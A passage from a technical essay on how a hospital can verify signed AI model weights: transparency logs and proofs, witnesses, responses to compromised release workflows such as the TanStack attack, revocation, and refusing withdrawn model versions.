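- N(7, 30) = 171 mod 97 = 74
- N(67, 74) = 571 mod 97 = 86

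The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries, here (4, 86). This is the signed tree head.

To prove that e3 is in the log, the operator supplies an inclusion proof, which consists of the two hashes that the verifier can't compute from e3, 30 and 67. The verifier hashes e3 to get 7, computes N(7, 30) = 74 and N(67, 74) = 86, and finds that 86 equals the signed root. If somebody had altered e3 so that it hashed to 8, the same steps would give 77 and then 4, and the proof would fail.

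With the toy function, unlike SHA-256, it's easy to find other inputs that lead to 86. Real logs also put one byte in front of an entry and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes before hashing, so nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

An inclusion proof needs about one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the log adds one level. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample proof with 3 hashes for a log of 8 entries. A log of a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion. At 32 bytes per hash, that is about 960 bytes.

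A consistency proof shows that a newer version of the log begins with all the old entries. Suppose the log gains two entries, which hash to 21 and 60. Together they give N(21, 60) = 72, and the new root is N(86, 72) = 36. Someone who remembers the old tree head (4, 86) needs only the number 72 to confirm that the new root extends the old one. If the operator had deleted or changed one of the first four entries, the left half of the tree would no longer hash to 86, and with a real hash function the operator could not produce a valid proof.

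### What the verifier checks offline

For a keyless signature, `model.sig` contains the log entry, the inclusion proof and the signed tree head. The hospital's verifier can therefore check all of this without contacting Rekor:

1. **The log's signature.** The tree head has a valid signature by the log's key, which the verifier already holds.
2. **The inclusion proof.** The hashes lead from the entry to the root in the tree head.
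3. **The match.** The entry contains the same signature and certificate as `model.sig`, and the hash of the same signed statement. The root hash of that statement's file list is *d*.
4. **The time.** The publisher signed within the certificate's 10 minutes.

Without the third check, an attacker could attach a genuine proof for somebody else's entry.

The order of the first two checks can differ. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts*, by Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, defines a standard format for such proofs and recommends leaving the root out of the proof. The verifier then has to compute the root from the entry before it can test the log's signature, so a carelessly written program can't accept a valid signature on a root unrelated to the entry.

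The source of the time depends on the version of Rekor. Version 1 signs the time itself. Version 2 doesn't, according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* (2025), so the signing tool gets a signed timestamp from a separate service and adds it to the bundle. A verifier for version 2 also needs that service's key.

Skipping the log can weaken other checks. Sigstore's package documentation *rekor* (2026) lists a flaw that let the signing tool Cosign accept signatures with expired intermediate certificates when the user had turned off log verification. The OMS library checks the inclusion proof for keyless Sigstore signatures, but a publisher who signs with an ordinary key or certificate, as NVIDIA does for its models, gives the hospital no log entry to check.

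### Detection without prevention

Suppose an attacker takes over the publisher's release workflow and signs altered weights. The signing tool records the signature in Rekor as usual, all four checks pass, and the key service releases the records key. The inclusion proof shows that the signature is public, but not that the publisher intended it. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers, but it holds them accountable".

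The inclusion check prevents the attacker from keeping the signature secret. Otherwise, the attacker could sign the altered weights, leave the signature out of the log, and show it only to the hospital's verifier. The publisher might never learn of it.

The log could help the hospital block the forged release if the hospital waited before accepting new releases. If its verifier accepted only signatures at least three days old, and the publisher read the log daily and warned its customers within another day, the warning would arrive before the verifier accepted the forged release. Every genuine release would also be delayed three days, including one that fixed a serious flaw. I think most hospitals could accept that delay for routine releases, but they would need a way to approve an urgent one by hand.

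### Someone has to read the log

OSS NA's *The Architecture of Accountability* (2026), a set of conference slides, models transparency as one party making a claim, another relying on it, and a third able to verify it. Here the claim is that the publisher intended this signature, and the hospital relies on it. Only the publisher can verify it, by comparing the log with its own release records, and a dishonest publisher has no reason to report its own misconduct. The hospital could notice a log entry without a matching announcement, but couldn't tell a theft from an unannounced test.

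Sigstore advises model signers to watch the log for their own identity and provides a program, rekor-monitor, to do this. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) suggests a hosted version as a next step, where signers would fill in a web form and receive alerts.

Monitoring a log has been difficult in practice. NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing* describes how the developers of its AICR software tried to monitor version 1 of the Rekor log for entries from their release workflow. The log's search index can't look up the workflow name in a certificate, so they had to read every entry. Reading one day's entries would have taken about 50 days. Version 2 serves entries in bundles of 256, which made reading about a hundred times faster, and a single worker can now keep up.

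NVIDIA therefore logs its signatures on AICR releases in version 2, but most signers don't use it. Sigstore had planned to make version 2 the default on its public service but now intends to keep version 1 "for the foreseeable future". Version 2 requires changes to signing and verifying programs, and a coming switch to quantum-resistant cryptography will require more, so Sigstore wants to disrupt users as little as possible until then. Version 2 is available in production to anyone who opts in.

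If the publisher signs to the version 2 log and monitors only that one, it won't see signatures that an attacker makes with its identity and records in the version 1 log. A verifier that accepts both logs would accept those forged signatures. The hospital should therefore accept only the logs that the publisher has promised to monitor.

Users can also search version 1 by querying a public copy of its data, which Blauzvern and Martin-Jones presented in August 2025 in *Announcing the Sigstore Transparency Log Research Dataset*. A publisher could search the copy for its own workflow, but would then depend on the copy being complete and up to date.

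### When the log's operator is dishonest

A monitor can find a forged signature only if it sees the same log as the hospital. A dishonest operator could show them different logs, which is usually called equivocation. It would keep two trees, one with the forged entry and one without, and sign a tree head for each. The attacker would show the first tree head to the hospital, and the publisher's monitor would receive the second. Both would pass every check described so far, because each tree's history is internally consistent.

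This attack requires the ability to sign as the publisher and either the log operator's help or its key, so it is much harder than hijacking a workflow. It also produces two signed tree heads with the same number of entries but different roots, which prove the fraud to anyone who sees both. However, the hospital and the publisher each see a different one, so neither can prove the fraud alone.

Independent witnesses solve this. Each witness stores the last tree head it signed, and signs a newer one only if the operator provides a valid consistency proof between the two. An honest witness therefore will not sign tree heads from two histories that have split.

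Suppose there are *n* witnesses, and the hospital's verifier and the publisher's monitor each require signatures from at least *k* of them. Any two groups of *k* witnesses share at least 2*k* − *n* members. If each requires 2 out of 3, the groups share at least one witness, so the log operator must corrupt at least one to show the verifier and the monitor different histories. If each requires 4 out of 5, the operator must corrupt at least three.

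Sigstore's November 2025 release notes for Rekor 2.0.1 list "Enable log witnessing" among the changes. The hospital benefits only if its own verifier requires the witnesses' signatures and the hospital has some reason to believe that the witnesses are independent of the log's operator.

### SCITT and its receipts

Rekor is one project's log, but the IETF has standardised a more general design called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). Birkholz and colleagues define its architecture in RFC 9943, published in June 2026. An issuer signs a statement about a product and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its registration policy, adds the statement to its log and returns a receipt. The receipt is a signed proof that the log includes the statement, in a format defined by Steele and colleagues. Anyone with the service's public key can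 check it offline.

The service must record its registration policy and trusted roots in the same log. An auditor can then recheck any old entry under the rules that applied at the time. An issuer can also register one statement with several services and attach all the receipts, so the hospital doesn't have to trust any particular log.

SCITT would suit the publisher's CoRIM manifests, since both use COSE signatures, although SCITT requires a subject as well as an issuer in the header. Rekor version 2 no longer has an entry type for COSE documents. SCITT may also suit keyless signers, because a service's trusted roots can include a pointer to an OpenID Connect login provider.

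A relying party may check only the receipt and skip the publisher's signature, on the grounds that the service has already verified it. The hospital has no reason to skip the signature, because it would then be trusting the service to recognise the publisher, and checking it takes almost no time.

According to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page, the programming interface is with the RFC Editor, the last stage before publication, and the IETF's steering group is due on 17 December 2026 to consider a receipt format for another kind of log. The page also lists dozens of related drafts, many by individuals and many about AI agents. One from November covers logging releases of model weights and attestation when a machine activates them, but it has no formal standing.

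### Project Oak: logging claims that someone could disprove

*A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that attestation can't rule out flaws or backdoors. Two existing systems add a log to help outsiders look for them.

Project Oak is a Google research effort to process sensitive data on protected servers. For each release of its runtime software, Google (2023) explains, the Oak team signs an endorsement and records it in a log. A client that connects to a server then checks three things:

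- The measurement in the attestation report equals the one in the endorsement.
- The Oak team's signature on the endorsement is valid.
- The endorsement has a valid inclusion proof.

Before signing, the team's tools check a record of how the build service produced the program. Project Oak's *Release Transparency for Confidential Computing* adds that, if the build is reproducible, outsiders can rebuild the program from source and compare digests. The hospital can't check M3 this way because it can't repeat the publisher's training.

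As long as its operator is honest, a transparency log guarantees that any version with a valid inclusion proof is public. Google concludes that the client is also using the same publicly endorsed version as every other client, but an inclusion proof alone doesn't guarantee that. If the team has endorsed two versions and both are in the log, a server could run one for most clients and the other for a chosen few.

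An endorsement can also contain a claim. A sample claim in Project Oak's *Claim Transparency* reads "Oak trusted runtime does not store or log any parts of the incoming request", and each claim has a start and an end date (one day apart in the sample endorsement). The repository with these documents has been read-only since April 2024, but the idea has continued. In a 2025 talk, *Binary Transparency via Endorsements*, Binder, who works on Oak, proposes time-limited endorsements that developers sign and record in Rekor. Binder wants every claim to be falsifiable, meaning there is a clear process for showing it to be wrong.

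For the summariser, "M3 is safe for clinical use" would fail that requirement, but "M3 omits a drug dose in fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries of this public test set" would meet it, provided that someone outside the publisher can run M3 on the test set. Once the claim is in the log, the publisher can't quietly withdraw it after somebody proves it false.

### Apple: accepting only what the log lists

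Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs AI models on servers for requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes measurements of all the code on these servers in a transparency log. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) explains that a user's device encrypts a request only to servers whose attested measurements match a release in that log.

Unlike an Oak endorsement, which can make a claim about the software, Apple's log mainly identifies the software, so researchers have to find out for themselves what it does. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, or once a relevant update is available, whichever comes first. A bad release could therefore handle private requests for weeks before outsiders could examine it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers list the releases, check the log's consistency, and run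 the software on their own Macs. Apple also offers up to $100,000 to anyone who can run unattested code on the service.

Apple's devices compare digests with a list, but in practice this is a signer rule, because Apple writes both the software and the list, and the user approves nothing. The log adds the requirement that the signer list its releases publicly. Apple can add any release it likes, but it can't make a special version for one person without listing it where everyone can see it, unless it also keeps two histories of the log.

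Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) describes the service's expansion to Google's data centres, with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple still controls which software its devices trust, and it has added an append-only record of the hardware in use. Apple is phasing in the protections over a summer preview, according to the announcement.

### Does logging reveal unreleased models?

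Publishers may object to a public log because it can show competitors what they are working on. An entry for a keyless signature contains the certificate, which includes the repository's name. If a publisher signs an experiment from a repository called `paediatric-summariser`, anyone who reads the log learns of the product. The number and timing of entries also show how often the publisher signs. Birkholz and colleagues warn that such data could reveal the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its products.

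However, the entry doesn't reveal the model. Sigstore now lets clients send Rekor version 2 a hash of the signed document instead of the document, so the file names and their digests stay private too. Once the model is public, anyone can match it to its entry and see when the publisher signed it, but by then the date is rarely secret.

The publisher can reveal less through the remaining details by using a neutral repository name. It can also keep unfinished models out of the public log by signing them with an ordinary key or a private copy of Sigstore. It would then sign again through the public log at release, in line with CoSAI's advice to sign both early and at publication. SCITT would also allow a log that only customers and auditors can read, although fewer people would then be looking for mistakes.

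The objection is a good reason not to log every experiment. But once the publisher offers M4 to hospitals, the model's existence is no longer a secret, so the objection only weakly supports exempting it.

### The hospital's rule with a log

Let *L* be the set of logs that the hospital accepts. Its rule becomes:

The policy accepts the weights if *B* passes, an OMS signature σ over a statement with root hash *d* meets the four keyless conditions for the publisher's workflow, and the bundle proves that σ is in one of the logs in *L*.

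The last condition represents the first three offline checks, which use that log's public key. The fourth check, on the time, was already one of the keyless conditions.

The publisher has agreed to record its signatures in Rekor version 2 and to monitor it every day, so *L* contains only version 2 logs. Sigstore's *Rekor v2* page says to expect a new log about every six months, which keeps each log to a manageable size. The hospital gets the new keys from Sigstore's signed list, leaving out version 1. It also keeps the keys of closed logs so that M1 still passes after its log closes. If the publisher had recorded M1's signature only in version 1, it would have to sign M1 again.

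Sigstore aims to keep the version 2 service available 99.5% of the time, which allows about 44 hours of downtime a year. An outage could delay the signing of M4, but the hospital's verifier would keep accepting M3 because the verifier never contacts the log.

A hospital that pins digests can also use the log when its staff add *d*₃ to the list. If they copy the digest from a web page, an intruder could show them a different page from the one everyone else sees. If they also require a logged signature over the same digest, the intruder must also be able to sign as the publisher, and the signature will appear in the public log.

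Under either rule, the hospital should keep each bundle it accepts. If the publisher later finds a log entry it didn't make, the hospital can search its records for that signature to find out whether the forged model ever received the key.

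## How is a compromised signer cut off?

When the publisher finds a log entry it didn't make, the hospital has to stop accepting the publisher's new signatures and decide which old ones it can still trust. The method depends on what the attacker controls.

An attacker who steals a long-lived key can sign weights anywhere, at any time, until every customer rejects the key. Attackers can also hijack login accounts. According to a University of Calgary write-up, a phishing e-mail in September 2025 gave attackers control of the npm account of Josh Junon, who maintained JavaScript packages, some with over a billion monthly downloads. An attacker who controlled a keyless signer's account could request certificates from Fulcio in the signer's name without stealing a key. A hijacked workflow is harder to notice because the publisher's own release process signs the attacker's files.

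Fulcio's 10-minute certificates make a stolen signing key useless almost immediately. They don't stop someone who controls an account or a workflow, because that person can get a new certificate whenever the old one expires. Forged signatures also stay valid after their certificates expire, as genuine ones do. Sigstore's *Threat Model* states that Sigstore does not handle account compromise, leaving recovery to the login service and revocation to each verifier's policy.

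### The TanStack attack

TanStack makes open-source libraries for web applications and distributes them through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Its release workflow runs on GitHub and proves its identity with an OIDC token, as the hospital's publisher does. TanStack's *Postmortem* gives this timeline for 11 May 2026.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 10:49 | The attacker opens a pull request, a proposed change to the code. A workflow that measures the size of proposed changes runs without anyone approving it. |
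| 11:11 | The attacker adds malicious code to the proposal, and the same workflow runs it. |
| 11:29 | The workflow saves altered build files in a cache that the release workflow also uses. |
| 11:31 | The attacker empties and closes the pull request. The altered files stay in the cache. |
| 19:15 | A maintainer merges an unrelated change, which starts the release workflow. It loads the altered files. |
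| 19:20 | The attacker's code reads the identity token from the build machine's memory and publishes the first malicious packages. |
| 19:26 | A second run publishes another set. |
| 19:50 | An outside researcher reports the attack. |

In six minutes, the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. OSV's *Malware in @tanstack/* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026) explains that each package stole credentials from any computer that installed it, then tried to infect other packages that the victim maintained. According to SLSA (2026), a project that sets security levels for software builds, the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the name of the AI company Mistral.

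The packages came with signed statements that correctly named TanStack's repository, its release workflow and the main branch. SLSA calls these statements indistinguishable from those on genuine packages and notes that a check for the expected builder would have passed. The hospital's check for an exact match on account and issuer would have passed too. The method isn't specific to JavaScript, so an attacker could use it to make a release workflow sign altered weights.

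GitHub's records of the two runs did show something wrong. Both runs failed, and the workflow skipped its normal publishing step because tests had failed, yet packages appeared on npm. An alert for this combination could have revealed the attack within minutes, but TanStack had no alerts on its own releases. According to its post-mortem, detection took about 20 minutes, although the timeline there puts the report about 30 minutes after the first malicious release. TanStack considers itself lucky that the malware broke the tests, because a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

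An alert for failed runs would probably not have caught an attack two months later, because the release process worked as intended on unauthorised source code. On 14 July, an attacker published five malicious versions of packages from AsyncAPI, another open-source project. Microsoft (2026) reports that the attacker pushed malicious code to the project's repositories under the name of its bot account, and the normal release workflows then published it. The signed statements were again accurate. A contributor had demonstrated the underlying weakness in April, and a proposed fix was still under review when the attack happened.

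SLSA's Build Level 3 requires a build service to keep one build from altering another's cache and to keep signing secrets away from the code it builds. Either protection would have blocked the route through TanStack. The hospital could ask for both before it lists a workflow in *S*, but neither would have stopped the unauthorised source code in the AsyncAPI case.

### Keeping the good models

The quickest response is to delete the publisher's workflow from *S*. Sigstore's *Don't Panic*, a guide to handling account compromise, starts with this step. Deleting the workflow blocks the attacker at the next request, but it also blocks M1, M2 and M3.

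A cut-off time lets the hospital keep older models. Let *T* be the cut-off, *t* the time of signing, and *R* a list of digests that the hospital has approved again after an investigation. The rule becomes:

Accept if *B* passes and either *d* ∈ *R*, or the signature meets all the earlier conditions and *t* < *T*.

*T* should be the time when the attacker could first have influenced a release, which may be well before the first forged signature. TanStack's attacker poisoned the cache almost eight hours before publishing anything. If the release workflow had run during those hours, it could have built a planned release from altered files. OSV's advice was to return to versions from before 19:00, seven and a half hours after the cache was poisoned. That cut-off is safe only if no release between the poisoning and 19:00 used the cache. For most of the packages, the last good version dated from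 March.

### A compromise that began earlier than anyone thought

Suppose the publisher signs M1 on 10 January, M2 on 3 March and M3 on 12 May. On 2 June, its workflow signs a model X that nobody at the publisher recognises. The hospital hasn't adopted a waiting period for new releases, so it accepts X immediately.

- **4 June, 09:00.** The publisher finds the log entry and warns its customers. The hospital sets *T* to the start of 2 June. X fails, and the other three models still pass.
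- **9 June.** Investigators find that the attacker had been able to change the workflow since 20 April. The hospital moves *T* back to that date.
- **11 June.** The publisher shows that the digest of M3 matches one that its training team recorded before the release workflow handled the files. The hospital adds *d*₃ to *R*.

| Model | Signed | 4 June | 9 June | 11 June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
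| M1 | 10 January | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| M2 | 3 March | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| M3 | 12 May | Accept | Refuse | Accept, by digest |
| X | 2 June | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

M3 fails on 9 June even though the publisher meant to release it, because the attacker could have altered the weights before the workflow signed them. The hospital's tests couldn't rule this out, since a backdoor can stay hidden in testing. The training team's record shows whether the weights were altered, provided the attacker couldn't reach the training systems. Without such a record, M3 would stay blocked, and the hospital would have to investigate every patient record M3 had processed since May.

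Between 9 and 11 June, the hospital can run M2, which the publisher has not yet withdrawn.

Once the publisher repairs its workflow, it will want to sign M4. A stolen long-lived key needs replacing, but Sigstore points out that a recovered keyless identity can return to the policy. If it does, the hospital needs a second time, *T*₂, and accepts signatures made before *T* or after *T*₂. Alternatively, the publisher can sign from a new repository, and the hospital can make the old identity's cut-off permanent.

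Choosing *T*₂ too early lets the attacker back in. Grafana Labs, a software company, ran the TanStack malware on 11 May, replaced its exposed credentials and believed it had finished. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that it had missed one. An attacker used that credential from 14 May to copy the company's code repositories, and the security team learned of this only from a ransom demand on 16 May. If a model publisher made the same mistake, a customer that readmitted it after the first clean-up could accept forged models.

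### Where the time comes from

The cut-off works only if the attacker can't choose *t*. With a stolen long-lived key, an attacker can write "1 March" in the signed statement or set the computer's clock back, and the signature will still be mathematically valid. The verifier therefore needs a timestamp signed by a party the attacker doesn't control.

Keyless signing makes backdating harder because Fulcio dates each certificate, so an attacker who takes over the workflow on 20 April can't get one dated 1 March. The verifier still needs a trustworthy signing time *t* to rule out signatures made with a key after its certificate expired.

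Version 1 of Rekor supplies that time itself but, as Sigstore's *Timestamps* explains, doesn't include it in the Merkle tree. The log's operator could therefore change it later without detection. In version 2, the time comes from a separate timestamp authority, so a dishonest log operator can't change it alone.

Sigstore recommends that the timestamp authority timestamp the signature, not the signed file. Otherwise, an attacker could get a timestamp for malicious weights in March, steal the publisher's key in June and then sign the weights with it. The timestamp would show that the weights existed in March, but a verifier could wrongly treat March as the date of the signature.

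The verifier must also refuse a signature that has no signed time. OSV's *sigstore has insufficient validation of integration timestamp during verification* describes a flaw that made Sigstore's Python library trust an unsigned time when no signed one was present. OSV rates the flaw as low severity, and version 3.6.0 of the library fixed it.

Models signed with ordinary certificates may have no trusted signing time. According to a feature request in the model-transparency project, which develops the OMS signing tool, the tool doesn't add timestamps to these signatures, although the bundle format already has a field for them. If the publisher's key leaks, the hospital then has no trusted signing time to compare with the cut-off, but it can use its own records. If it stored M3's signature on 13 May, it knows the signature existed by then. For any model without such a record, it would have to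 approve the exact digest.

### Revocation lists and their replacement

Certificates for long-lived keys have a standard revocation mechanism. The issuing authority publishes a signed list of the certificates it has revoked, and verifiers download the list regularly. A verifier can instead check a single certificate's status with the authority online.

The IETF's format for these lists has fields for the reason and for an "invalidity date". /n software's *TElInvalidityDateCRLExtension class* quotes an older version of the standard, which defines this as the date when the key is known or suspected to have been compromised. It can be earlier than the revocation date, so it can serve as the cut-off *T*. But the field is marked non-critical, so software may ignore it, and the hospital has to check what its verifier does with the date.

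Revocation depends on someone discovering the theft. For publicly trusted code-signing certificates, the issuer must revoke within 24 hours of confirming that a key is compromised, according to Encryption Consulting. An undetected thief can keep signing until the certificate expires, which can take up to 460 days for certificates issued since March 2026. A bare public key has no issuer to revoke it, so each customer must remove the key from its own policy.

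Some signing services can also revoke individual signatures. AWS's *Revoke signatures generated by Signer* warns that revocation is irreversible and recommends it only in critical cases.

Fulcio has no comparable list of publishers' certificates because its short-lived certificates are meant to make revocation unnecessary, as Sigstore's *Security Model* explains. The customer edits its policy instead, which is simpler for a hospital with one verifier than downloading and checking lists. But the publisher has to reach every customer, and any customer that misses the e-mail will keep accepting X. A certificate authority can warn every verifier that reads its list.

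Sigstore can revoke its own keys, such as Fulcio's. Its signed list of keys can mark a key as compromised from a given time, so that earlier signatures remain valid. The hospital's verifier must fetch this list regularly for revocations to take effect.

### Services that already have the key

A service that received the records key on 3 June can keep using it after the policy changes at 09:00 on 4 June. Some new releases of the key may also still succeed after the change, because in the passport model a service can present a cached attestation result that the verifier signed under the old policy.

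Suppose attestation results last one hour, and the service's software must erase the key after six hours unless it passes attestation again. A service running X could get a result just before 09:00, use it to obtain the key just before 10:00, and keep the key until nearly 16:00. The policy change would therefore need almost seven hours to take full effect. If the key service refused results issued before the change, the delay would fall to six hours. The hospital could shorten it further by requiring attestation more often, but a verifier outage would then interrupt the summaries sooner.

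Repeated attestation works here because the hospital has changed its policy. The machine is unchanged and the service reports the same digest as before, but the verifier now rejects it.

The time limit also relies on the service's software to erase the key. This is reasonable if only the weights are malicious, because the attested program that loads them is still the approved one. It is less safe if the model comes in a format such as Python's pickle, which can run code when loaded, because malicious weights could then take over the program and copy the key. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a deployment policy rule.

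The hospital can't recall a key once someone has copied it. It can encrypt the records again under a new key, but anyone with the old key and a copy of the old encrypted files can still read them. It's better to limit in advance what each key opens. If the hospital has 600,000 records under one key, one forged model puts all of them at risk. If it adds 400 records a day and uses a new key each day, a service that receives only the current day's key from 2 to 4 June can read at most 1,200 records. But the hospital would then have to manage many more keys, and a service that summarises a patient's whole history would need many of them at once.

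Besides stopping new key releases, the hospital should therefore stop sending records to any service running X, have the cloud company restart the service with an accepted model, and use its attestation records to find out which patients' data X received.

### Requiring two signers

The hospital could avoid relying on one workflow by having the verifier accept the digest *d* only if it had two valid signatures. One could come from the publisher's release workflow and the other from the publisher's training team, which would sign the finished weights on a separate system.

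X would then never have passed, because the training team didn't sign it. M3 could have stayed in use on 9 June, since the training team's signature showed that the release workflow hadn't altered the weights. The hospital would still have needed to cut off the workflow, but it could have waited for the investigation without exposing records to X.

The benefit of requiring two signers depends on how independent they are. If each has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year and the risks are independent, the chance that both are compromised that year is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500. But if both use a build platform that has a 0.5% chance of a failure that compromises both, the combined risk is at least 1 in 200. These figures are invented, but they show why two workflows that share a cache provide little extra protection. A second signer that automatically signs whatever the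 first one signed adds no protection.

For ordinary software, the second signer can rebuild the program from source. SLSA describes independent "rebuilders" whose separate machines would not have used TanStack's poisoned cache. They wouldn't have helped against the AsyncAPI attack, because they would have built the same malicious source. Repeating the training of model weights is usually impractical, so a second signer has to confirm something else, such as that the weights are unchanged since training or that they passed an outside auditor's tests.

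Requiring two signatures also slows releases. The training team would have to sign each release too, 36 times a year at the rate assumed earlier, and could sign only once the files were in their final format. If either signer is unavailable, an urgent fix has to wait.

Accepting any two of three signers would reduce these delays and let the publisher keep releasing models after losing one signer. Sigstore uses a similar arrangement for its own root keys, where three of five holders must sign a change. However, an attacker could then target any of three pairs. With the same 2% risk for each signer, the chance that at least two are compromised in a year rises to about 1 in 850.

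If both signers work for the publisher, their signatures also don't protect the hospital if the publisher deliberately signs a harmful model. The hospital would need to make an outside auditor one of the signers or sign approved models itself.

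## How is a withdrawn model version refused while its publisher stays trusted?

On 1 July, the publisher finds that M2 sometimes writes milligrams where a patient's record has micrograms, and it withdraws the model. M1 and M3 don't have this fault, and the hospital still wants to trust the publisher for them. Nobody forged anything this time, so M2's signature and log entry stay valid.

Under a plain signer rule, the cloud company can keep serving M2 and receiving the records key. It may have missed the announcement, or M2 may be cheaper to run than M3. Security engineers call a return to an old signed version a rollback. To prevent one, the hospital needs to supplement the signer rule with a list of refused digests, a minimum version number, endorsements that expire, or a list of active versions.

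### A list of refused digests

Let *N* be the set of refused digests. The verifier rejects any weights whose digest *d* is in *N*, even if its other rules allow them. M2 came in three file formats, so the hospital adds three digests to *N*. The verifier still accepts M1 and M3.

If an entry is missing from a refusal list, the verifier accepts a bad model and probably nobody notices, whereas an entry missing from a pinned list soon draws complaints because the verifier refuses a good model. A withdrawal notice in the transparency log wouldn't help by itself, because the verifier checks M2's inclusion proof offline and that proof doesn't cover later entries.

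PCs have used this arrangement for years through UEFI Secure Boot, a firmware check that lets only approved programs run at startup. The firmware accepts programs signed under certain certificates, unless a refusal list called dbx contains the program's hash or its signer's certificate. Most PCs trust a certificate under which Microsoft signs other companies' boot loaders. One of these is shim, a small program that starts many Linux systems and then checks the next boot loader, usually GRUB 2.

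BootHole, a flaw in GRUB 2 that became public in 2020, let attackers get around Secure Boot with correctly signed software. According to shim's *SBAT.md*, the response added 150 hashes and 3 certificates to the dbx revocation list on ordinary PCs, using 10 kB of the 32 kB typically available. With earlier entries, the list could reach almost 15 kB, so two more events of that size would have exceeded the available space. The response was also slow. Eclypsium's *Boothole How it Started How Its Going* (2021) described it as still under way the following April.

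Some old boot loaders were missing from dbx until 2026. ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* describes 11 signed shims, all version 0.9 or older, that PCs still accepted that year. An attacker could copy one onto a machine that had never used it, much as the cloud company can load M2. ESET reported the shims on 16 February, and Microsoft added their hashes to dbx on 9 June, 113 days later. One came from Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.2, although Red Hat's *UEFI Secure Boot* describes refusal files from 29 April 2021 as covering all of Red Hat's vulnerable shims older than version 15.4. ESET adds that nobody can reliably say how many others remain, because the public record of shim reviews began only in 2017.

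The hospital is better placed. Even if it refused all 36 digests that the publisher signs in a year, the list would grow by only 36 × 32 = 1,152 bytes, which a server can easily store. The publisher can also find every version it has signed in its log entries. But the hospital still has to hear about each withdrawal.

### A minimum version number

After BootHole, shim's developers worked with Microsoft to introduce Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT). Each boot component carries a generation number covered by its signature, and the machine stores a minimum number for each component. When developers fix a serious flaw, they raise the number in the repaired release and then raise the minimum, which blocks every older copy without taking extra space.

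Shim has enforced these minimums since version 15.3, but older shims don't check them. ESET points out that an attacker can start an old signed shim and use it to load a copy of GRUB 2 that SBAT would have blocked. PCs therefore still need the hash list for software that predates the numbers.

Microsoft made a similar change to the Windows boot manager after the BlackLotus malware exploited old signed copies. According to *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023), Microsoft first tried to list the vulnerable copies. In April 2024 it abandoned the list and offered to block the certificate behind all of them instead. In July 2024 it added a minimum version number. Customers still have to turn these measures on themselves, and the guide gives no date for making them compulsory.

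For models, the publisher would sign a security version number together with the digest and the product label, as enclave authors do in SGX. The hospital's verifier would hold the minimum accepted number, so the cloud company couldn't avoid it by loading old software. The verifier should treat a model without a signed number as version 0.

### Why one number fits models badly

A minimum version number works only if a higher number means a safer version. This is usually true of a program's security fixes, because developers carry them forward into later releases, but models don't have such a simple order.

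Suppose the publisher numbers its models in order of release. In June, it also fine-tunes M2 (trains it further) on children's records and signs the result, P1. P1 inherits M2's errors with units, but nobody knows this yet. On 1 July, the publisher sets the minimum accepted number to 3 to exclude M2.

| Model | Made from | Number | Confuses units? | With a minimum of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
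| M1 | New training run | 1 | No | Refuse |
| M2 | M1 | 2 | Yes | Refuse |
| M3 | M1 | 3 | No | Accept |
| P1 | M2 | 4 | Yes | Accept |

The verifier gets two of the four wrong. It refuses M1, which some departments may still use because they tested it thoroughly. It also accepts P1, and a doctor who relied on the summary could give a child a thousand times the intended dose.

SBAT uses two numbers to handle parallel product lines. In an example in shim's documentation, every vendor fixes a flaw in GRUB, and the shared GRUB number rises from 3 to 4. One vendor merges the fix incorrectly. Raising the shared number again would force every other vendor to release a new version for no reason, so the vendor that made the mistake raises a separate number for its own product from 1 to 2. Machines then require at least 4 for GRUB and at least 2 for that vendor's product.

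The publisher could similarly give each model one number for the base model it came from and another for its product line. P1 would then carry M2's base number, 2, and a minimum of 3 would block it. M1 would still fail unless the publisher signed it again with a higher number. Re-signing it would amount to approving models one by one, which a list does more simply.

A minimum works better when every version up to some point has the same flaw, or when the publisher abandons a whole product line. For unsupported software, shim's documentation recommends raising the product's minimum above the number of its last release.

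### Endorsements that expire

The publisher can also sign a short statement, with an end date, that a digest is still current, and renew it for as long as it supports the model. Binder proposes time-limited endorsements of this kind for software. The hospital's verifier accepts M2 only if it has an unexpired statement for *d*₂, so the publisher withdraws M2 by letting that statement expire.

Suppose each statement is valid for 7 days and the publisher renews it daily at 09:00. The publisher renews M2's statement on 1 July and withdraws the model an hour later. A verifier that doesn't learn of the withdrawal can accept M2 until 09:00 on 8 July. If the publisher had withdrawn M2 just before the next renewal, the verifier could have accepted it for about 6 more days.

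More generally, if statements last *V* and the publisher renews them every *R*, a verifier that receives no news of the withdrawal keeps accepting the model for between *V* − *R* and *V* afterward. If the renewal system breaks, the publisher has the same range of time to repair it before the verifier starts refusing M3. The shortest time, *V* − *R*, applies when the system fails just as a renewal is due.

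| Statement lasts | Renewed every | Longest time M2 stays acceptable | Shortest time to repair renewal before M3 fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 6 hours | 1 day | 18 hours |
| 7 days | 1 day | 7 days | 6 days |
| 30 days | 1 day | 30 days | 29 days |

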